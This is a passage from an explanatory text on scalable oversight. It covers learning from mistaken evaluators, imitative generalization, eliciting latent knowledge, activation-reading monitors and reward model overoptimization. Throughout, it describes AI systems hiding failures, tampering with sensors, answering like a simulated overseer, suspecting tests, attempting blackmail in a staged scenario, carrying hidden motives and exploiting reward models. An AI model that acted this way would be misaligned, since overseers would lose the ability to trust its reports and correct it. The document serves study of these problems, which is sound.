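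An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved would make no such errors on average, but training changes how the system behaves. The reviewer's 10% estimate was too pessimistic while the system was honest, but once the system has learned to hide failures, half of the clean logs are false.

### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

Suppose the learner knows about the reviewer's 10%. Writing $w$ for the value of a working patch and $h$ for the value of a hidden failure, it learns from the comparisons that

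$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,h = 2.5.$$

The true values, 3 and −2, fit this equation, but so do 0 and 25, which describe a reviewer who places a high value on hidden failures. No number of comparisons between clean logs and failing ones will distinguish the two pairs. Lang and colleagues call what the comparisons leave undetermined the ambiguity.

Now suppose that some logs mention a skipped test, and the reviewer thinks half of these hide a failure. If the reviewer doesn't care about the note itself, comparisons with these logs add a second equation, $0.5\,w + 0.5\,h = 0.5$, and the only solution to both equations is $w = 3$ and $h = -2$. The learner can therefore infer how much the reviewer dislikes hidden failures, even though the reviewer was never certain that any particular log hid one.

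In the general theorem, $B$ is a table of the probabilities that the evaluator gives to each course of events after each observation, and $\Gamma$ is the map that adds up rewards into returns. The evaluator's choices determine the true return, up to a constant, exactly when

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

The condition is that every nonzero return function that some reward function could produce has a nonzero average under at least one of the evaluator's beliefs. The NumPy example meets this condition, but a similar example, in which the assistant can suppress error messages from installing a graphics package, doesn't. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average of the returns in the two cases. Even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may therefore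 conclude that suppressing errors is good.

Lang and colleagues tried both methods on four versions of these examples, with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. The standard method learned the wrong behaviour every time. The method that took the beliefs into account learned the right behaviour in three versions and failed in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too.

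They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred return. If the learner assumes the reviewer doubts 11% of clean logs instead of 10%, it infers values of 3.06 and −2.06. This effect is much smaller than the one Skalse and Abate found for discount factors, because the no-ambiguity condition excludes the large, cancelling amounts that caused it there.

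The size of the error in the inferred values still depends on how much the reviewer's beliefs vary. Suppose the note about a skipped test had raised the reviewer's suspicion only from 10% to 12%. A learner that assumed 13% for the clean logs, an error of three percentage points, would then infer that the reviewer prefers hidden failures, valuing them at 11.2 points and working patches at 1.2.

### Finding out what a person believes

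All of this takes the beliefs as given, but an earlier method learns them from behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who act sensibly on a wrong idea of how the world works, such as a driver who skids because an icy road doesn't behave as expected. The method takes a person's actions on tasks where the goal is known and finds the beliefs about cause and effect that would make those actions nearly optimal. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goal on new tasks.

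Beliefs have their own identifiability problem. If the learner sees only one task, it can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues address this by collecting behaviour on several tasks, which a single belief of this kind can't explain. They can also require that any effect the person expects from an action is one that some available action really has.

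Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and according to the learned model, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant then inferred where each player was trying to go next and chose the thruster that would take them there in the actual game. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated "My intended actions were carried out" 2.75 on average without the assistant and 5.25 with it.

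The method depends on knowing the goals in the training tasks, much as Shah and colleagues' learners did better when they knew some of the rewards. Reddy and colleagues report that learning beliefs without known rewards is possible in principle but usually too difficult in practice. In a simulated grid, an existing method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than guessing but much worse than theirs. The beliefs were also simple, and those in the continuous tasks had at most seven parameters to fit.

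People who judge an AI system hold beliefs about its abilities as well as its past actions. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. In a study with human participants, simple interventions changed people's beliefs about the agent's abilities and significantly changed their preferences. People can also mispredict what will happen after an interaction ends, an error that *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes from seeing only part of the work.

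### Belief models

A full table of beliefs about everything that might have happened is out of reach for any realistic task, and people don't hold such beliefs anyway. A reviewer thinks about whether the patch works and whether it is safe, not about the state of every file. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe the evaluator by a belief model with four parts:

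- a set of features, the quantities in terms of which the person thinks about events;
- a map that turns a reward object, such as a list of weights on the features, into the true return of everything that could happen;
- a map that turns the same reward object into the return the person perceives after each observation;
- the set of reward objects that the model allows.

For the reviewer, the features could be "the patch works" and "the patch hides a failure", and a reward object is a pair of weights. The true return uses the features' real values, and the perceived return uses the values that the reviewer believes in. With weights of 3 and −2, the model gives:

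| What happened | Works | Hides a failure | True return | What the log shows | Believed: works | Believed: hides a failure | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working patch | 1 | 0 | 3 | Nothing unusual | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Working patch | 1 | 0 | 3 | A skipped test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden failure | 0 | 1 | −2 | Nothing unusual | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Hidden failure | 0 | 1 | −2 | A skipped test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
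| Visible failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | The failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model represents the person if a single allowed reward object produces both the person's true return and the return the person perceives. The learner sees feedback based on the perceived return, searches for a reward object that would produce it, and reads off the true return. For a reward object $v$, write $\Lambda v$ for the true return and $Ev$ for the perceived one. If the allowed objects form a linear space $\mathcal{V}$, the ambiguity vanishes when

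$$Ev = 0 \;\text{ implies }\; \Lambda v = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Any change to the weights that leaves all the perceived returns unchanged must then leave the true returns unchanged too. The learner doesn't need to determine the weights exactly. If two features always occur together, both in fact and in the person's mind, it doesn't matter how the learner divides the weight between them.

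In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the reviewer misses a vulnerability in code. If a reviewer never suspects vulnerabilities, the believed value of that feature is always zero, so the reviewer's choices carry no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. If the reviewer notices them in short patches but overlooks them in long ones, the learner can infer the weight on vulnerabilities from the short patches and apply it to the long ones. A plain reward model would instead copy the reviewer's mistakes.

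### Covering the true model

The designer still has to pick the right features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with belief model covering. One model covers another if, for every reward object the second allows, the first allows one with the same true and perceived returns. The designer then only needs a model that covers the true one.

Suppose the designer isn't sure whether the reviewer also cares about tidy code, and adds tidiness as a third feature with weight $t$. The new model covers the old one, because a reviewer who cares only about correctness is the case $t = 0$. The reviewer doesn't see the code, but believes that 40% of visibly failing patches are tidy and 80% of all the others. Comparing each of the other two logs with a visible failure now gives

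$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,h + 0.4\,t = 2.5, \qquad 0.5\,w + 0.5\,h + 0.4\,t = 0.5.$$

There are three unknowns and two equations. These reviewers, among others, would all give the same feedback:

| Weight on working code | Weight on hiding a failure | Weight on tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 5 |
| 0 | −5 | 7.5 |
| −1 | −6 | 10 |

A system that served the third reviewer would write tidy code whether or not it worked, and one that served the fourth would prefer code that didn't work. The smaller model had no such ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. But if the larger model has no ambiguity, the learner recovers the true return, and nobody needs to know which smaller model was right. In the example, the designer could show the reviewer the code of two failing patches, one tidy and one untidy. If the reviewer is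 indifferent between them, then $t = 0$, which determines the other two weights.

In ordinary prediction, more data of the same kind soon makes up for a larger hypothesis class. A larger model of the evaluator's beliefs requires new kinds of comparison, in which those beliefs vary in ways they didn't before. Uncertainty about the beliefs also requires new kinds of comparison. A designer who doesn't know whether the reviewer doubts 10% or 30% of clean logs can cover both possibilities by giving each its own copy of the two features, but the two equations from the original logs can't determine the resulting four weights.

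### Taking the features from a foundation model

Nobody can list by hand every feature that an evaluator might care about, so Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. When such a model processes a record of what an AI system did, its internal activations are long lists of numbers that encode much of what the record contains. The designers would use these numbers as the features.

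They would also adapt a copy of the model to understand events as the evaluator does, and use its activations as features representing what the evaluator believes. They would use the evaluator's feedback to fit a reward function on those activations, then apply that function to the activations of the original model, which has the full record and understands it better. In the reviewer's case, the adapted copy's activations would represent a clean log as accurate, while the original's would reflect the disabled test.

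This works only if the activations cover whatever the evaluator cares about, in a form that a simple reward function can use. The adapted copy must also make the same mistakes as the evaluator. Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, shows that designers can adapt a model to predict people's choices, but a copy could predict choices well without its activations matching what people believe. The reward function's weights must mean the same thing in both models, although adapting the copy may change how it encodes things. The original model must also represent what really happened, because the correction fails if it misses the vulnerability too.

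Removing ambiguity may be the hardest requirement to meet. If the activations consist of 4,000 numbers and the reward function has a free weight on each, the evaluator's beliefs must vary in thousands of independent directions before the feedback determines the true return. If they don't, the designers have to restrict the weights, which can exclude the true reward function.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work, and no published test seems to have followed. Something like it is still needed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that the earlier approach of Lang and colleagues needs hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to the open-ended tasks AI agents now do.

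## Generalizing to questions the overseer cannot answer

A reviewer who sees only a log of test results could still find the disabled test by reading the patch, but some questions can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI system rewrites an operating system in two million lines of code, and the reviewer wants to know whether the new version contains a back door. No one can read all the code soon enough to be useful, so no one can score an answer. The designers can train a model to answer this question about small programs, where people know the truth, but then they have to rely on it for the operating system.

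The $\log_2(1/w)$ bound doesn't cover that step because it relies on the learner seeing outcomes. Once the learner stops seeing them, two hypotheses that fitted the training answers equally well keep the ratio of weights that the prior gave them, even if they disagree about every question that nobody can check.

Neural networks can differ in this way. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on their training data but generalize differently because they compute their outputs in essentially different ways. It concludes that standard testing can't assure us that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe.

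### Why the default prior might be unsafe

In 2020 Christiano argued that this makes a neural network's implicit prior a safety problem. The prior is biased towards simple functions and differs from what a person would believe after seeing the same data. This might not matter for safety if it affected well-behaved and badly behaved systems equally, since both would be neural networks. Christiano thinks it would hurt well-behaved systems more, because they need answers to different questions. A system built only to increase a bank balance can check its progress by reading the balance. A system meant to serve its overseer has to predict whether a plan will leave people worse off in ways that nobody can measure, and its prior may lead to wrong answers on those questions.

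*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of Christiano's idea, explains why a network might go wrong on questions the overseer can't answer. The network could learn to give accurate answers, or to give whatever answers will look best to its trainers. The second policy may be simpler, because it deals only with things that people can verify. Training can't distinguish the two, because it can reward accuracy only where someone can measure it.

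Christiano also worries about universal priors, which contain programs that act as priors themselves. He imagines a programming language so clumsy that a program must repeat every character ten times to do anything interesting. Suppose the best model of some data takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language and 10,000 when written directly in the clumsy one. An interpreter for the sensible language might take 200 characters, or 2,000 in the clumsy language, and the original 1,000 can then follow unchanged. This indirect version totals 3,000 characters, so it gets nearly all the weight.

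He expects something similar even in a good programming language, because drawing programs at random is a poor way to form beliefs. A reasoning agent can do better before seeing any data, for example by ignoring all hypotheses in which nobody exists to make predictions. If a program for such an agent is short compared with the number of bits its better beliefs save, the universal prior will predict the world through the agent. The agent may predict well only because doing so currently serves some other goal, which would make it a malign hypothesis. It could then stop predicting well, without penalty, on questions nobody can check.

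Christiano is unsure how serious these problems are in practice, but sees a reasonable chance that they will do harm. As a remedy, he favoured giving the system a prior so good, by the standards of people's own considered beliefs, that no agent inside it could do better.

### Learning the prior

His method, which he called learning the prior, has people do the generalizing. Let $D$ be a large set of questions with known answers, and $D^*$ a set of different questions that the designers care about. If $D$ were small, a person could study it and then answer questions from $D^*$, and a network could learn to copy those answers. Nobody can study billions of examples. The system therefore searches for a text $Z$, perhaps a few pages of background assumptions, that contains the lessons a person would have drawn. The best text is the one with the highest value of

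$$\log_2 \text{Prior}(Z) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log_2 P(y \mid x, Z).$$

$\text{Prior}(Z)$ is how plausible a person finds the text $Z$ before seeing the data. $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability that a person who takes the text as true gives to answer $y$ to question $x$. The sum is Bayes' rule in logarithms, and the person has to consider only one text or one example at a time. Networks trained on samples of these judgments predict the remaining judgments.

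Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a simplified version of the method, developed with Christiano at OpenAI, and illustrates it with photographs of dogs. The labellers know dogs but not the names of the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled photographs stand on grass.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, 100 of which show huskies, and no other dog stands on snow. A person who relies on a text gives the right label a probability of 0.95 when the text points to it and 0.05 when the text points away from it.

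| Background text | Plausibility to a person | Prior, in bits | Fit to 1,000 photographs, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 1 in 1,000 | −10 | −74 | −84 |
| "A husky is any dog with a lot of white in the bottom half of its picture" | 1 in a billion | −30 | −74 | −104 |
| "A husky is a hairless dog" | 1 in 1,000 | −10 | −499 | −509 |

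The data rule out the text describing a hairless dog. They fit the other two texts equally well, so the text describing a wolf-like dog is favored by 20 bits, or a factor of about a million, entirely because people find it more plausible. A network trained directly on the photographs might well rely on the white pixels, which are easier to detect than a breed, and a million more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

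People then consult the winning text while labelling a random sample of the unlabelled photographs, say 5,000 out of 500,000. A network learns to copy their labels and labels the other 495,000. For a husky on grass, it learns to give "husky" a probability of 0.95, whereas the text about white pixels would have led to 0.05.

It is unreasonable to ask anyone for the probability of a whole text, so Barnes would have people say which of two texts is more plausible. The networks that imitate their judgments need new training data as the search reaches texts unlike the earlier ones.

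If we simply trained one network to predict the answers and explain its reasoning, then penalized explanations that sound fishy, nothing would tie the explanations to the computation behind the predictions. In Barnes's version, people use the text to make the predictions, so the text has to contain whatever makes the predictions accurate.

### Whether the strange prior comes back

Readers of Christiano's proposal soon objected that it only moves the problem, because the network that copies people's answers is still a neural network with the same strange prior. Two architectures trained on the same human answers would almost certainly disagree on some inputs, and the disagreement could come only from the architectures.

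Christiano replied that the prior does little harm when a network is used on the same kind of question it was trained on. People can answer as many randomly chosen questions from $D^*$ as the designers will pay for, and the network then answers other questions from $D^*$. The person, rather than the network, generalizes from snow to grass, using the text as a guide.

One reader pointed out that this leaves room for rare failures. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions, and the network goes on to answer 100,000 more from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random to one question in 100,000, it has a 90% chance of giving none in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

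Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only good average performance and that designers need some other protection against failures too rare to appear in training. He thought the method was still progress, because without it nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one, so searching for rare failures would be pointless. A conservative imitator's queries could then help too, because the overseer can answer them with the text in hand.

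*Notes on Learning the Prior* reports a comment by Rohin Shah that training gives the system an incentive to generalize as people do, but that the system might still seek power and answer like a person only as a means to that. The review adds that "the same pool" is an idealization, because real use happens later than training, and a network might learn to change its answers based on the date or to notice that nobody can modify it any more.

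### What the text would have to contain

A few pages of text would limit the system to what a person could do with a few pages of notes. To compete with a network trained directly on $D$, the text has to hold everything such a network would learn. Christiano imagined a whole library that people would consult with help from AI. For example, two AI systems might debate what the library implies about a question, quoting the few passages that matter, while a person judges.

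Searching for such a text is hard because no gradient shows which change of wording would improve it. Barnes suggests having people propose candidates and training a model to propose more like them. A more basic problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A description of everything a vision system has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is unclear what instructions would help a person predict how a protein folds.

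Barnes therefore considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels, such as "this neuron indicates dog ears". With text alone, a blind person trying to identify the dogs would have to work through the picture pixel by pixel. With labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could manage the task without examining the details inside each detector.

The labels could be wrong. For example, a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the training photographs perfectly. The hope is that a person who saw the "husky" output respond to snow, and not to ears, tail or coat, would find the labels implausible and give the labelled model a low prior. The method resembles an older proposal, microscope AI, in which people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves without ever running the network as an agent. Barnes would search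 directly for knowledge in a form people can understand, instead of extracting it after training.

By 2021 Christiano had also moved towards this view and thought that $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it competes with. Barnes said in a podcast interview that year, quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, that nobody had a version in mind that seemed likely to work, although some completely impractical versions would do the right thing.

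People also have to judge how plausible $Z$ is, even when it is as long as a library and nobody can read it all. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2022, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through it. Suppose $Z$ consists of 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.004%. If they all restate the same fact, it is 99%. The two cases differ by more than 14 bits. For comparison, 20 bits separated the sensible account of huskies from the absurd one.

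A person can judge only a few statements at a time, and the probabilities of small groups of statements don't determine the probability that all of them are true. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the statements "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 1 or 4" are both true with probability one quarter, and so are all three. If "it shows 2 or 3" replaces the last statement, each pair still has probability one quarter, but all three can never be true at once. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities of the pairs to convince a judge that an impossible set of statements is plausible.

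Designers also cannot sort the statements into unrelated groups, because a model that generates them could move from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red" in tiny steps, with each statement closely related to its neighbours and no clear boundary between groups. Irving hoped for a weaker rule, under which judgments about small groups would be accurate enough for a known margin of safety, but nobody has found one. Using people's own prior therefore requires a way to measure it on objects too large for any person to grasp.

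### A reporter and a simulator

Later work leaves the network's prior as it is and tries to get honest answers out of the network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera look just as good on video.

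To forecast the video correctly after the camera has been compromised, the predictor must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the predictor uses it but doesn't output it. They propose adding a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The designers train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

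Two reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever the person would be right. If the system replaces the diamond with a perfect fake and is asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A neural network can represent both, so the hypothesis class is not the obstacle. With perfect labels, the two have the same loss on every training example, so the prior determines which one is learned.

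With imperfect labels, the data favour the simulator. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 1% of them wrong in ways the simulator predicts. If both reporters allow for a 1% rate of random slips, the simulator gives each wrong label a probability of 0.99 and the translator gives it 0.01. Each mistake then favours the simulator by about 6.6 bits, and all 100 by about 660, so the simulator would end up more probable even if the prior favoured the translator by 600 bits.

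There is also little reason to expect the prior to favor the translator. The translator's length depends on how differently the predictor and a person represent the world. If the predictor tracks what lies at every point in space, the translator has to find the diamond among those points and report its location in terms a person uses. That is fairly easy for a diamond, but a more capable predictor might use concepts that no person has. The simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions from videos, and that model stays the same however strange the predictor's concepts become.

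Designers could try to change the prior by penalizing features of the simulator. For example, they could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator ignores most of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for such ideas, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary as required but give people no new information. When the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this modified simulator is too.

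In 2021, Hubinger analysed another way to favour the honest reporter. The system gets two output heads, and training keeps only networks whose heads agree on every question that people understand. In the network he hoped for, one head answers honestly and the other predicts what a person would say. These heads can agree only if the network models people accurately, so this requirement fixes part of that model, and the bits needed to specify that part no longer count against the network in the prior. In the network he wanted to avoid, both heads predict a person. They agree even if the model of people is poor, so the requirement doesn't fix any part of it.

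The honest network has to specify an honest head and a test for which questions people understand. If those take 200,000 bits and the rule saves 300,000, the honest network starts 100,000 bits ahead, but if they take 400,000, it starts 100,000 behind. One reader saw no particular reason why the saving should be large enough, and Hubinger left the question open.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case. One of them, the builder, would propose a method, and another, the breaker, would describe a plausible situation in which it fails. This process can show which methods lack a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often real networks learn the wrong reporter.

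### Experiments with stand-ins for the overseer

Researchers can't yet directly test how a system generalizes to questions no human can check, but they can set up experiments in which the supervisor is less capable than the system and the experimenters know the answers. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small language model act as the overseer. They fine-tuned a much stronger model on its labels and measured whether the stronger model learned to copy the small model's mistakes or to do the task.

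The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors, but plain fine-tuning left them well short of what they could do with correct labels. When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, with training that also encouraged it to trust its own answers where they differed from the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on a set of language tasks. The gains were much smaller for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to modelling an overseer.

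The result suggests that a pretrained network's prior can favour doing the task over predicting the supervisor. The researchers warned that the result may not carry over to human supervisors, because GPT-4 had little practice at predicting GPT-2's mistakes, whereas language models train on text full of human mistakes. The Centaur experiments support the warning, since Llama was good at predicting people's choices even before fine-tuning. Such a network may already have learned much of what it needs to simulate a human overseer.

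Mallen and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations still contain the correct answer when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them in the contexts where the model gave wrong answers. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than those it was trained on.

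The harder questions are more like the vault, and the drop from 89% to 75% is fairly modest. But these models had learned to answer truthfully or untruthfully depending on a single word, and the truths were ordinary facts that people already had words for. The probe therefore did not have to translate alien concepts into human ones, the step that Christiano and colleagues expected to be hard.

### Reading activations as text

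Since then, several groups have trained language models to describe the activations of other language models in words. Most used questions whose answers the researchers knew from the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this restricts the training to a narrow set of cases and relies on the describer to generalize from there. A reporter trained only on the easy questions about the vault has the same weakness.

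Their own method needs no labels. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a paragraph of text. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that text alone. Training rewards text that leads to a good reconstruction. Leaving out an important part of the activation would make the reconstruction worse, even if no person could have noticed the omission.

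The two copies first learn from summaries of the text that the target model had read so far. With these summaries, the reconstruction typically captures about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average activation and 100% means a perfect match. Further training raises this to 60–80%, so the later descriptions contain information that the summaries lacked. The method does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that starting with summaries and adding a penalty was enough to keep them readable.

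Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from applying the method to Claude models. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the method's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, though it never wrote this down. The rate was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. No one can check these rates directly, because no one has independent access to what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic and found that the signs of suspicion became rarer, as they should if the descriptions are accurate.

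They also checked whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the second with "rabbit", according to the descriptions. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This kind of test doesn't require an overseer who knows the right answer. If a description were only something a reader would believe, there would be no reason to expect that editing it would change the poem in the predicted way. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, though.

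A similar check works for single concepts. Anthropic's Jacobian Lens finds patterns in Claude's activations that correspond to words Claude hasn't written. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026), replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail a supervisor, the patterns included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. With those patterns switched off, it attempted blackmail in some runs.

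For an overseer, the most relevant test is whether the descriptions reveal something that the model's outputs hide. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had automated auditors look for the motive. Without access to the training data, auditors found it 12–15% of the time if they could read the descriptions and less than 3% of the time if they couldn't, even with other interpretability tools.

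The descriptions also contain false statements. One wrongly stated that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors tend to get the theme right but the details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more often true. People can't check a claimed motive against the text as they can a quotation, so the known error rate applies only to claims that people could have checked by themselves. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long record, since it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

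An overseer now learns less from what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which is roughly what imitative generalization needs if $Z$ is to hold everything a network has learned. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team prioritized work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

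## Acting on a wrong model of the overseer

A system that searches for the action its model of the overseer rates highest tends to find actions the model overrates, so even a rare error can determine what the system does. Suppose a model of the code reviewer scores a thousand possible patches correctly except for one, which contains a back door and gets the highest score. A system that submits the highest-scoring patch will always submit the one with the back door, even though the model is wrong about only one patch in a thousand.

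### Optimizing against a reward model

When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, its answers improve for a while and then get worse. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. Measuring it takes a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human overseer with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and had it pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the choices and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers.

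They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original one. The gold scores closely followed two formulas, the first for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning:

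$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and returns to zero when $d = 5$. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

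Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ in the example doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it out to $d = 5$. More data also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy with 3 million parameters presumably cannot reproduce a model with 6 billion, so its hypothesis class is misspecified. A bigger proxy reduces the approximation error, and more comparisons reduce the estimation error. Gao and colleagues found that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust to optimization, which is weak evidence that only the combined error matters.

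If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise with a third of the true score's variance, about three quarters of any gain in the proxy score would be real. Such noise would slow progress but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any that the proxy trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the optimized system then writes answers so long that this is no longer true.

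Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimization should help. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, splitting the optimization into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score. Many developers penalize KL divergence to keep the system near its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty did no better than stopping early.

The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiments don't cover overseers who are mistaken about what they see. Gao and colleagues also warn that their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for systems that can.

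A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods have the same problem because the comparisons still have to represent everything the overseer would have said.

### Whether bigger reward models fail less

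Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. To see how the number of comparisons $M$ affects the result, they raised it from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy led to.

The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If this relationship is exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%, and another 500-fold increase adds about 22%. The growth is slow because optimizing against a reward model is much like picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a bell curve rises only as $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the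 rest. Aouad and colleagues prove that no way of fitting the reward model avoids this limit in their simplified setting.

They also derive how far to optimize. The KL divergence should grow in step with $\log M$, since stopping sooner wastes information and going further exploits errors. The trend held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. A curve in $\log M$ fitted the data nearly as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so they are more certain that growth is slow than of its exact form. They have not yet tested the trend on human preferences or on a system in training.

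Larger judges still train better systems. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges to train a system with 4 billion. In a fit across 16 configurations, each doubling of the judge's size raised the trained system's Elo rating by about 136 points. At that difference, it would win about 69% of comparisons against the system trained by the smaller judge. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the system it trained.

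The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason in writing before deciding beat judges that answer directly on held-out comparisons, but that this lead shrinks and often reverses once a system trains against the judges. A designer who picks the judge that does best on held-out comparisons may therefore pick the one that does worse in training.

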